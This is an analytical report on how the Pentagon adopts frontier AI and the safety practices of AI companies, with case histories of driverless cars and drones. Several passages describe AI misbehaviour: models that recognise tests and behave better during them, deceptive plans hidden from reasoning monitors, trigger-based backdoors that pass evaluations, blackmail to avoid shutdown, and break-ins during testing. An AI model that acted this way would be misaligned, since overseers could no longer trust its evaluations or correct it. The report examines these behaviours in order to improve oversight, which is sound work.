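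The documents behind the four 2025 contracts became public because The Intercept sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has published them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Each company agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. In a newsletter article on OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command, Poulson put the amount the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's contract at about $2 million.

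All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision under which data goes both ways. CDAO had said the partnerships would help the companies understand national security needs and give the Pentagon experience with the models. A company that learns those needs while still developing a model can adjust its tests and safeguards to suit them. What it later supplies would then be partly the Pentagon's work, much like the "indirect spin-on" that White and colleagues described in 1996, in which the military pays to shape a commercial product early.

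OpenAI and the military began working more closely in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract was extended to classified networks. Under the amended terms, OpenAI's engineers work inside the military and can go to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers appeared to be the first to show the extent of this collaboration.

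The papers reveal much less about safety. The February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for both companies' classified-network contracts, so the missing section is only weak evidence that the companies accepted less oversight.

The most specific and most disputed testing term appears in one version of OpenAI's contract, which requires the company to deliver testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this version was an earlier draft from the Pentagon and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon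 has since said that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. It evidently wanted the company's skill at testing and refining models, but not all the restraints the company trains into them. If so, the Pentagon was choosing which of OpenAI's practices to adopt, as it had done with civilian safety standards.

### What alignment research asks of military users

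CNAS wrote *Off Target* for officials who will have to make such choices. It uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the objectives people intended, and argues that misalignment differs from unreliability. Improving an unreliable targeting system makes it choose the right targets more often, but improving a system that has learned to choose the wrong targets may only make it better at finding them.

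This can happen in two main ways. In specification gaming, a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the reward in training. A program trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level learned to go right, and kept going right when researchers moved the coin. Both systems would have passed a test that resembled their training.

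Testing is harder still when a model can recognise a test. On some evaluations for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, misbehaviour became more common.

A simple calculation shows why this matters to a buyer. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and r its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, then:

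measured rate = (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. The tests would show misbehaviour 1 per cent of the time. In real use, where nothing looked like a test, the rate would be 5 per cent. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, but tests would still understate how often they misbehave.

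Procurement rules could make deception by AI models harder to detect. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch a plan to deceive there. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning contained such a plan, developers would have a motive to train models to leave the plans out of their reasoning, and the models might still deceive. CNAS takes this lesson from published research, much of it by AI companies. A procurement officer used to penalising every visible defect would probably not reach the same conclusion independently.

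CNAS also doubts that the companies' methods will transfer directly. Developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work can require withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. A model would have to do these things when authorised without starting to do them in other situations.

Its recommendations mostly ask the government to build abilities of its own:

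- Treat alignment as a separate issue in buying, testing and deploying AI, and hire people who understand the research.
- Build test environments that closely imitate real national security systems, so that models are less likely to recognise a test.
- Assume that a model is working against its operators, give a team of testers the same access as the model, and see whether they can cause harm without being caught.
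- Buy from at least two independent developers for sensitive work, so that one company's model can check another's.
- Develop ways for companies to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

CNAS also wants public money for alignment research that competing companies may neglect. It wants more independent evaluators because developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own products.

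CNAS acknowledges that some of the most alarming results came from contrived experiments, such as one in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, and that misbehaviour in real use had been milder. Later disclosures that models had broken into other companies' systems during tests make the risk harder to dismiss as artificial. But researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes misalignment more likely, so CNAS's concern that it might is mostly inference.

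### The trade-off between competence and control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that even a state with the Pentagon's resources lets suppliers know more than it does because it cannot have both the most capable private experts and the most control over them. Strict oversight slows the experts down and reduces the independence that makes them useful, while loose oversight lets them neglect what the state wants or develop things it does not want.

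They expect the choice to depend on two pressures. Rapid technological change pushes a government to give companies freedom, because officials cannot keep up. Strong competition with another power pushes it to take control. Johansen and Kruck apply this to autonomous weapons in the United States and find a different combination in each of four periods:

| Period | Technological change | Competition with China | Main form of control | Example |
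|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies pool their abilities | DARPA funds public and private AI research |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | The Army relies on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own expertise | The Pentagon sets up a joint AI centre |
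| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules with monitoring and penalties | The Pentagon keeps a list of vetted commercial drones |

Dissatisfaction with each arrangement led to the next. Future Combat Systems was meant to produce networked teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army treated Boeing almost as a partner, which made oversight difficult for officials who had fewer skilled staff. The programme was eventually cancelled. Attempts to build expertise inside the state also disappointed. The Navy planned a combat drone, changed its requirements repeatedly and ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft. Critics blamed a shortage of expert staff, whom private companies could more easily attract.

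Johansen and Kruck measured competition partly by military spending. The United States spent about 13 times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measured technological change by patents, computing power and official descriptions of breakthroughs. They also looked for documents in which officials gave these pressures as reasons for their choices. Party politics explained the pattern less well, since the lighter approach of the George W. Bush years continued under Barack Obama.

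The theory fits all four periods, but four periods in one country are a small test, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the study classifies change as strong in the 2000s but moderate in the late 2010s, mainly because patenting had levelled off, even though computing power for training doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months in both periods. The study also tracks who controls innovation rather than how individual safety practices move.

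The theory only partly fits the events of 2025 and 2026. Both pressures remained strong, so it would predict binding rules, but the July 2025 agreements, with their shared information and joint prototypes, look more like the pooling of the 1990s. Johansen and Kruck allow for overlap, and they doubted that the regime of the early 2020s would last. Their account suggests that officials and legislators may try to reverse the Pentagon's reliance on company safety practices once its drawbacks become clear.

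### Why the military still has to do its own testing

The main objection to the reversal view is that testing a model reveals little about a particular military use. If a company finds that its model gets an important fact wrong in one of every 500 summaries, an office that produces 20 summaries a day would see an error about every 25 days, while a command that produces 10,000 would see 20 errors a day. The harm from these errors depends on whether an analyst checks the original and whether the summary could lead to an air strike, and the company's test cannot measure either. The error rate could also be higher for intercepted messages that an enemy wrote to mislead.

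Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, gave DefenseScoop a similar argument about the 2025 awards. She said that even routine office work can feed into important decisions, so small errors can build up until they cause civilian harm. She also said that military and other safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment of the supplier's claims. On this view, the AI companies' own evaluations also need independent assessment.

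The reply is that the military cannot do this assessment well without the companies. Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, and the models passed standard safety evaluations. A military tester who did not know about the trigger would probably have approved them too. CNAS concludes that a buyer needs to know what went into the training, and only the developer can provide that. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model would have to come from both the companies' internal tests and the government's own. The companies can therefore be the main source of evidence about the model, but the military still has to do its own TEVV on the system that uses it.

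The Pentagon was slow to explain how it would vet AI companies' models. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, an official replied that the Pentagon would assess risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices". Shanahan called the answer a missed opportunity because it did not mention test and evaluation. In August 2026, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing is only part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), since a chatbot that protects its users' data can still give them bad advice.

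U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets a broader requirement. It orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, with test procedures, performance standards and documentation requirements. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of the final use, which is the point of the objection. The Pentagon must finish the framework by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt until the Pentagon deploys them for operations.

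Use is growing faster than these deadlines allow for. A system needs only 500 users a year to meet the size test for "major", and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal already had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The framework may also be weaker in practice than the law suggests. An analysis in Lawfare points to a new "Barrier Removal Board", which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said would target anything that slowed the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

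In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require more disclosure from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which models had evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of learning that it was material. Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts binding rules like these. If the bill passed, the knowledge would still come from the companies, but the Pentagon would decide what they had to report and when.

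The Pentagon can also draw on civilian government testing. Under Section 1533, it must work out how to use other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. One likely source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work includes evaluating models before companies release them. In May 2026 the centre had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

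Safety testing could also move from the military to the civilian sector. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. Civilian agencies would then depend on the military to check models built by civilian companies.

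## The view that AI companies borrowed defence's words and lowered its thresholds

AI companies often describe their safety evidence in terms that military engineers already use, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". Critics say the companies have changed the methods and risk thresholds these terms refer to, so defence officials may accept weak evidence because its name is familiar. On this view, the safety practices that AI companies supply to the military are poor copies of ones it already had.

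Khlaaf and West (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, later made a similar point about the Pentagon's 2025 contracts.

### How the argument works

Khlaaf and West start from a question nuclear engineers faced during the Cold War: how safe is safe enough? They distinguish a risk threshold from risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will accept. Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, but whether the benefits justify that risk is a political question. In their account, American legislators, regulators and experts settled that question for nuclear power through public deliberation, and the result became a precedent for other dangerous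 systems, including military ones.

Nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have made their own judgements about this, which they defend by pointing to a race with China and to speculative catastrophes. The companies present their evidence in the vocabulary of safety engineering. An official who has to sign for a system's risk could see the words "safety case" and assume that the system meets military standards. Civilian regulators sometimes follow military practice, so if armed forces get used to unreliable AI, power companies and police forces may accept it too.

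Khlaaf and West's main example is the safety case. Traditionally, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets that limit. The version of Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework that they examined reversed this order. The company would set a robustness target on the basis of a safety case, so the safety case would help determine the standard it was supposed to meet.

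They also object to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", arguing that developers define neither the catastrophe nor an acceptable probability. They are only partly right. One paper they criticise, by Clymer and colleagues, defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but that definition covers only severity, not how unlikely such an event has to be.

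### Starr's thresholds and safety integrity levels

The historical part of the argument relies heavily on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr used accident statistics to infer which risks Americans accepted. He concluded that people would tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater if they had chosen them than if the risks were imposed on them.

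Starr later distinguished two ways of counting harm. One treats a single person losing a year to injury as worse than 365 people losing a day each, while the other adds up the days lost and treats the two as equal. He associated the second with autocratic governments and military organisations, and thought democracies used a mixture of both. He also thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave decisions about them to others. Khlaaf and West see the argument for winning an AI race as a return to the second way of counting, with technologists making the decisions.

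*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed that a plant should never expose a person to more than about a 10⁻⁴ chance of death per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which was comparable to the risks of everyday life. It proposed that designers aim for 10⁻⁸, with the large gap allowing for errors in the estimates.

The second number contains a mistake. Starr equated 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million, and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. Khlaaf and West repeated the mistake in a note, as did the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸, since he described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The University of Delaware's *Risk Comparisons for Involuntary Risks*, which uses 1980 figures, puts the annual risk of dying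 in a flood at 1 in 455,000. A hundredth of that is about 0.02 per million, which is closer to 0.01 than to 0.1. The mistake does not affect the argument about AI, but it would matter to anyone who used the figure as a real limit.

A limit on deaths does not tell an engineer how reliable a particular valve or program has to be. Safety integrity levels (SILs) help with this. They set a range for how often a protective system may fail when it is needed:

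| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. At SIL 3, a failure probability of 0.1% reduces risk by a factor of 1,000, and one of 0.01% reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

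Suppose the pumps at a fuel depot would overfill a tank twice a year without an automatic shut-off, and the regulator will tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. The shut-off has to cut the overflow rate by a factor of 2 ÷ 0.001, or 2,000. It may therefore fail no more than 0.05% of the times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3. The regulator's limit determines the level, which in turn determines how much evidence the engineers need. Khlaaf and West use the table to criticise AI companies' frameworks for stating no comparable figures.

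### Where the borrowed terms came from

Red-teaming has the clearest military origin. In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side, and the armed forces later used the name for groups that attacked their own side's plans or defences. Computer security experts adopted it for staged attacks that test whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. In AI, it usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that developers can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West say that engineers would normally call this practice boundary testing or stress testing.

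The older kind of exercise tests the defenders as well as the product. At an AI company, it might test whether staff would notice someone stealing a model's weights, or a user assembling instructions for a weapon over several weeks. A list of prompts that the model refused does not show whether staff would notice either one. CNAS advises giving testers the same access a model has and seeing whether they can do harm without being caught, which is closer to the original meaning.

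TEVV is harder to assign to one sector, because civilian engineers have long verified and validated their products too, and NIST, the civilian standards agency, uses the term in its guidance on AI. The complaint is mostly that developers have replaced TEVV rather than redefined it. Verification needs a specification, and validation needs an intended use. A general test of a model's ability to solve puzzles has neither. Khlaaf and West draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

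The third practice is Anthropic's AI safety levels, which the company introduced in 2023 and modelled on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels set the precautions a laboratory must take according to how dangerous its organisms are. Histories of the field usually credit the US Army's biological weapons laboratories at Camp Detrick, Maryland, with much of the early containment equipment. But two civilian health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health, wrote the standard that Anthropic imitated, a 1984 manual that set out four numbered levels.

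The meaning also changed, because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has, whereas an AI company must test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest safety integrity levels (SILs) as another possible counterpart, but industry standards generally support SILs, while AI companies' levels depend on voluntary commitments. The numbers are not equivalent either, since AI safety level 3 does not specify how often a safeguard may fail, as SIL 3 does.

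Safety cases began in civilian nuclear licensing, but citations show that AI researchers borrowed partly from defence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes its definition of a safety case from a 2007 Ministry of Defence document. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites Defence Standard 00-56, among other sources, for the idea that a safety case should show the likelihood of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. These papers kept the military definition's link between safety and an acceptable level of risk, but that link does not specify what level is acceptable.

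### What safety engineers make of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reviewed the research on AI safety cases and agreed with much of the criticism. They mainly object that the research concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In established practice, a safety case starts early in development and continues until the system goes out of use. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has much less evidence that it is safe.

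Feakins and colleagues also found smaller mistakes, including one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. The template shows how a developer might argue that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model could cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for them, and tests the model on those tasks. Feakins and colleagues point out that in one place the template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It leaves out the argument for why the evidence is enough, though making that argument is the main purpose of a safety case.

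Some of the borrowing from defence was inaccurate. One influential AI paper recommended reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave had proposed the term as a replacement for "safety case" and the Ministry of Defence had rejected it. Another paper cited the ministry's 1997 standards for the idea that testing can stop once a developer has made a convincing case, but the ministry expects safety work to continue for as long as the equipment is in service.

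These look more like newcomers' errors than attempts to mislead. Khlaaf and West accept that developers may have weakened safety principles inadvertently, but they consider the AI companies' versions inadequate substitutes and want defence to keep its existing methods. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are worth repairing, and that the people who write them should borrow more from safety engineering.

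### Whether defence had a threshold to lower

One objection is that Starr wrote about civilian power stations. His was one of several proposals in the early 1980s, and experts disagreed about the numbers. A nuclear trade association suggested a maximum individual risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, a tenth of Starr's upper limit. According to the NRC, it held two workshops that included industry, universities and public interest groups, then published a draft policy for comment in 1982 and a revised version in 1983. It decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, puts this limit at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which matches neither of Starr's figures.

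Starr is also an awkward authority to cite against industry influence. By 1981 he worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, and he wanted safety goals to build on the nuclear industry's financial interest in protecting its plants, with the NRC covering what that interest did not. The NRC's process is a better example of what Khlaaf and West recommend.

The evidence behind Starr's early work was fairly weak. He claimed that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about six for involuntary ones. The involuntary results relied on only four activities, and Starr had not assigned a benefit to one of them, natural hazards. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave $100. They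 concluded that his results depended too much on his assumptions.

The nuclear precedent also omits deliberate misuse, a risk central to frontier AI. Many AI companies' thresholds concern this risk, such as someone using a model to plan an attack. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, so even the deliberation that Khlaaf and West admire did not produce a number for them.

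It is also unclear whether American defence had a fixed threshold to lower. Khlaaf and West describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but version E lets an official decide what risk is acceptable and does not use failure probabilities for software. Demanding a numerical limit from AI companies therefore goes beyond what the Pentagon requires for its conventional software. The demand is reasonable, but the lack of a number in a company's framework does not show that the company weakened a military rule.

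### Arguing about a model with no single use

A traditional safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas millions of people may use a frontier model for purposes its developer never considered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that a safety case can define the setting by who has access to the model and how, rather than by a specific use, and then cover everything those people might do.

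This works best for what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot cause the harm. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it matters little who uses it. The alternatives are a control argument, which holds that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model could cause harm but will not.

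In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) judged that capability tests were enough for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models could not cause them. It expected that more capable models would need other arguments. At least for cyberattacks, developers can no longer argue that the best models are incapable, since several broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. Those incidents also count against Khlaaf and West, who in 2025 treated concerns about dangerous capabilities as largely speculative. But they weaken the general-purpose reply too, because an argument that a model can be kept under control depends on where it is used. A company may be able to monitor a model in its own cloud but not on a military network.

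An inability argument also does not cover ordinary mistakes. A model that knows nothing useful about biological weapons could still mistranslate an intercepted message. Khlaaf and West's case is strongest here, because the harm from a mistranslation depends on how the military uses it.

A possible solution is to divide the work between the AI developer and its customer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They considered the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The developer would provide a safety case for the model as a component, and the robot company would build on it to argue that its own safeguards were adequate. The robot company would have to consider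 how long it would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what to do about unsafe code in robots already sold. A military buyer would face similar questions.

The researchers started from a safety argument about scheming that Google DeepMind published in 2025. At the start of that year, no frontier company had published a safety case, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*. But Barrett and colleagues say that developers still do not make component safety cases available to customers. Until they do, the division of work is mostly a proposal, and the military has to argue about a component without the first half of the argument, which should come from the developer.

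### Putting a number on failure

The other main reply is that nobody can justify a precise failure probability for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Despite their criticisms, Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. Proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, for example, was already difficult for much simpler software.

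The number of tests is not necessarily the problem, because an AI company could run tens of thousands automatically. If a safeguard passes n independent tests without a failure, and the tests are representative of real use, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Supporting the 0.1% limit for SIL 3 would therefore take about 3,000 tests, and 0.01% would take about 30,000. Barrett and colleagues stress that aviation-level reliability requires far more evidence, but many military uses would not need to meet that standard.

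It is difficult to make the tests representative. An attacker looks for the one prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and can then use it repeatedly, whereas the pressures on a valve are not chosen to make it fail. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. Even thirty thousand successes may therefore be weak evidence that the next case will succeed.

Developers can at least measure improvement. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Training a model to reason about safety rules before acting reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If that training counted as a protective system, it would have reduced the risk by a factor of at least ten, which is the minimum for SIL 1. The minimum for SIL 3 is a factor of 1,000. The comparison is rough because the figures come from artificial tests, but it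 gives some idea of how far AI safeguards may be from the levels Khlaaf and West have in mind.

Safety case researchers often estimate how confident they are that each claim in the argument is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to do this. Confidence can fall quickly as an argument gets longer. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If developers published these estimates, the weak points would be easier to find, even without a failure rate for the whole system.

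UK AISI's alignment team uses safety cases more modestly. In 2025 the team planned to sketch safety cases for promising techniques to find gaps in them, and said that no known technique would remain reliable for AI beyond human level. This use does not lower anyone's threshold, because the sketches are research tools and nobody is using them to approve a system. The danger Khlaaf and West describe arises if a company or official later treats a similar document as proof of safety.

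Barrett and colleagues suggest a precaution against that. The decision-maker would write a short statement claiming to understand the system and the safety case well enough, and listing what they did not understand. They would then have to explain, challenge and revise the argument. This could expose an official who recognised the term "safety case" but had not read the case itself. The researchers have devised tests for such a statement but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

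### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Khlaaf and West give several examples of armed forces using AI without adequate testing. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models are often inaccurate in Arabic. Another Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Proper validation should have caught that error. But neither example shows that an official accepted weak evidence because a company had called it a safety case or red-teaming.

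Records of individual approvals would be better evidence, because they would show whether officials asked for tests of the intended use or relied on a developer's general evaluations. The most direct way to test whether thresholds have fallen would be to compare the requirements for an AI system with those for the older system it replaced. If an air force used to reject target-recognition software that misidentified more than one vehicle in 1,000, and now accepts a model that misidentifies one in 100, it has lowered its threshold. If it never set a limit, the problem predates frontier AI.

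Error rates in service would help test the replies. If they were close to what the developer's evaluations had predicted, general testing would deserve more credit than Khlaaf and West give it. If they were much higher in military use, the case for separate thresholds for each use would be stronger. Most records of these errors are secret, but the Pentagon's assessment framework, due by June 2027, should show whether officials intend to set such thresholds.

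## Does safety practice travel with the technology? Driverless cars, drones and automatic collision avoidance

Much of the evidence on frontier AI is too secret or too recent to show whether a military buyer gets a supplier's safety practices along with the technology. Three older technologies have a longer record. Driverless cars grew out of races that the Pentagon paid for and became a civilian business. Drones spread from armed forces to civilian users and then back into war. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, later shaped a civilian standard. In each case, the technology and its safety practices moved at different times, and sometimes came from different places.

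### From the DARPA races to robotaxis

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the Pentagon's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles to speed up the work. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's won. The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place among other traffic on the streets of a closed air base in California. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

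DARPA required every vehicle to have an emergency stop that officials could trigger by radio, either to pause the vehicle or to shut it down. Officials followed the entrants in chase vehicles, and DARPA kept the public off the course. These rules worked for a race, but they depended on having a person close behind each vehicle and no bystanders. A company that wants to carry passengers across a city can't rely on either condition, and a sudden stop on a busy road can itself cause a crash.

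The technology moved to industry with the people who built it. Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. It is debatable how far this counts as spin-off. DARPA provided prizes and some development money, but universities and companies did most of the work, and the armed forces had no driverless fleet to copy.

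The safety standards came later, mostly from the car industry, which developed both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without relying on DARPA's rules. ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to the electronics in road vehicles and deals with faults, such as a brake controller that stops working. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers a system that has no fault but cannot cope with the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

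The American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the first standard specifically for fully driverless cars, on 1 April 2020, more than 12 years after the Urban Challenge. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes a 281-page document about the quality of a company's safety argument rather than the design of its cars. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, companies must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find the hazards. An independent assessor must check the safety case, but the assessor can come from inside the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* by Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard.

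Koopman is also the most likely link with defence robotics. In 2009 he and other engineers presented a safety monitor for unmanned ground vehicles at a defence industry conference. When UL 4600 came out, he was teaching at Carnegie Mellon and had co-founded Edge Case Research, which The Robot Report describes as providing tools and services for autonomous systems.

Defence's influence is harder to find in UL 4600 itself. UL lists military systems among the fields its expert panel covered, alongside car manufacturing, robotics, aviation, rail and process control. Companies that follow UL 4600 may also follow MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, and ISO 26262, but don't have to follow either. Defence was probably one influence among several, and the standard's central idea, the safety case, came from civilian industry.

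UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, gives a military buyer no acceptable level of risk or pass mark to use, and it does not cover road testing.

Waymo publishes crash comparisons between its cars and human drivers, which cover well over 100 million driverless miles and show far fewer injury crashes for its cars. The company did the analysis itself. No military programme has published results from anything close to this amount of driving without a person on board. The finishers in DARPA's Urban Challenge drove about 60 miles each.

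The evidence on how driverless cars perform in operation now comes from a civilian company, Waymo, overseen by civilian regulators. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. But Waymo's record would be of limited use to an army, because army trucks may have to cross unmapped ground while an enemy jams their GPS.

### Drones go to war without their geofences

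Armed forces were flying drones long before most people could buy one. The American Predator flew over Bosnia in 1995 and fired missiles in Afghanistan in 2001. But the makers of the small quadcopters that became popular after 2013 relied on cheap cameras, motion sensors and batteries from the smartphone and hobby industries, rather than scaling down the Predator. The most obvious military contribution to these quadcopters was GPS.

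Civil regulators based their drone rules on how and where people flew. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds without case-by-case approval if the pilot kept the drone in sight and normally below 400 feet. European Union rules that took effect at the end of 2020 divide flights into three categories by risk. For the middle category, operators can use a method called specific operations risk assessment, which an international group of aviation regulators developed. Operators using it consider who is on the ground below and which other aircraft could be nearby, and they must provide more evidence of safety for riskier flights.

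A simplified calculation of the risk to people on the ground is:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × area hit × people per unit of area

Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 flight hours and kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.002 per square metre, the expected rate is 0.001 × 10 × 0.002, or two deaths in 100,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the rate is 200 times lower, at one death in 10 million hours. An air force could use this calculation to plan a training flight, but it would be less useful in combat, where some of the people below may be targets and the enemy is trying to make the drone crash.

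By 2016 the Islamic State group was dropping grenades from commercial drones in Iraq. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used cheap drones in huge numbers. Geofencing, the best-known civilian safeguard, mostly did not carry over to military use. A geofenced drone checks its position by GPS and will not enter listed areas, such as the airspace around an airport. The Chinese manufacturer DJI added parts of Iraq and Syria to its list in 2017. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides installed software that removed DJI's restrictions. They also stopped the drones from broadcasting the pilot's position, which police use to find reckless pilots, because enemy artillery could use the signal to find soldiers. Many of the attack drones that workshops later built from parts never had a geofence.

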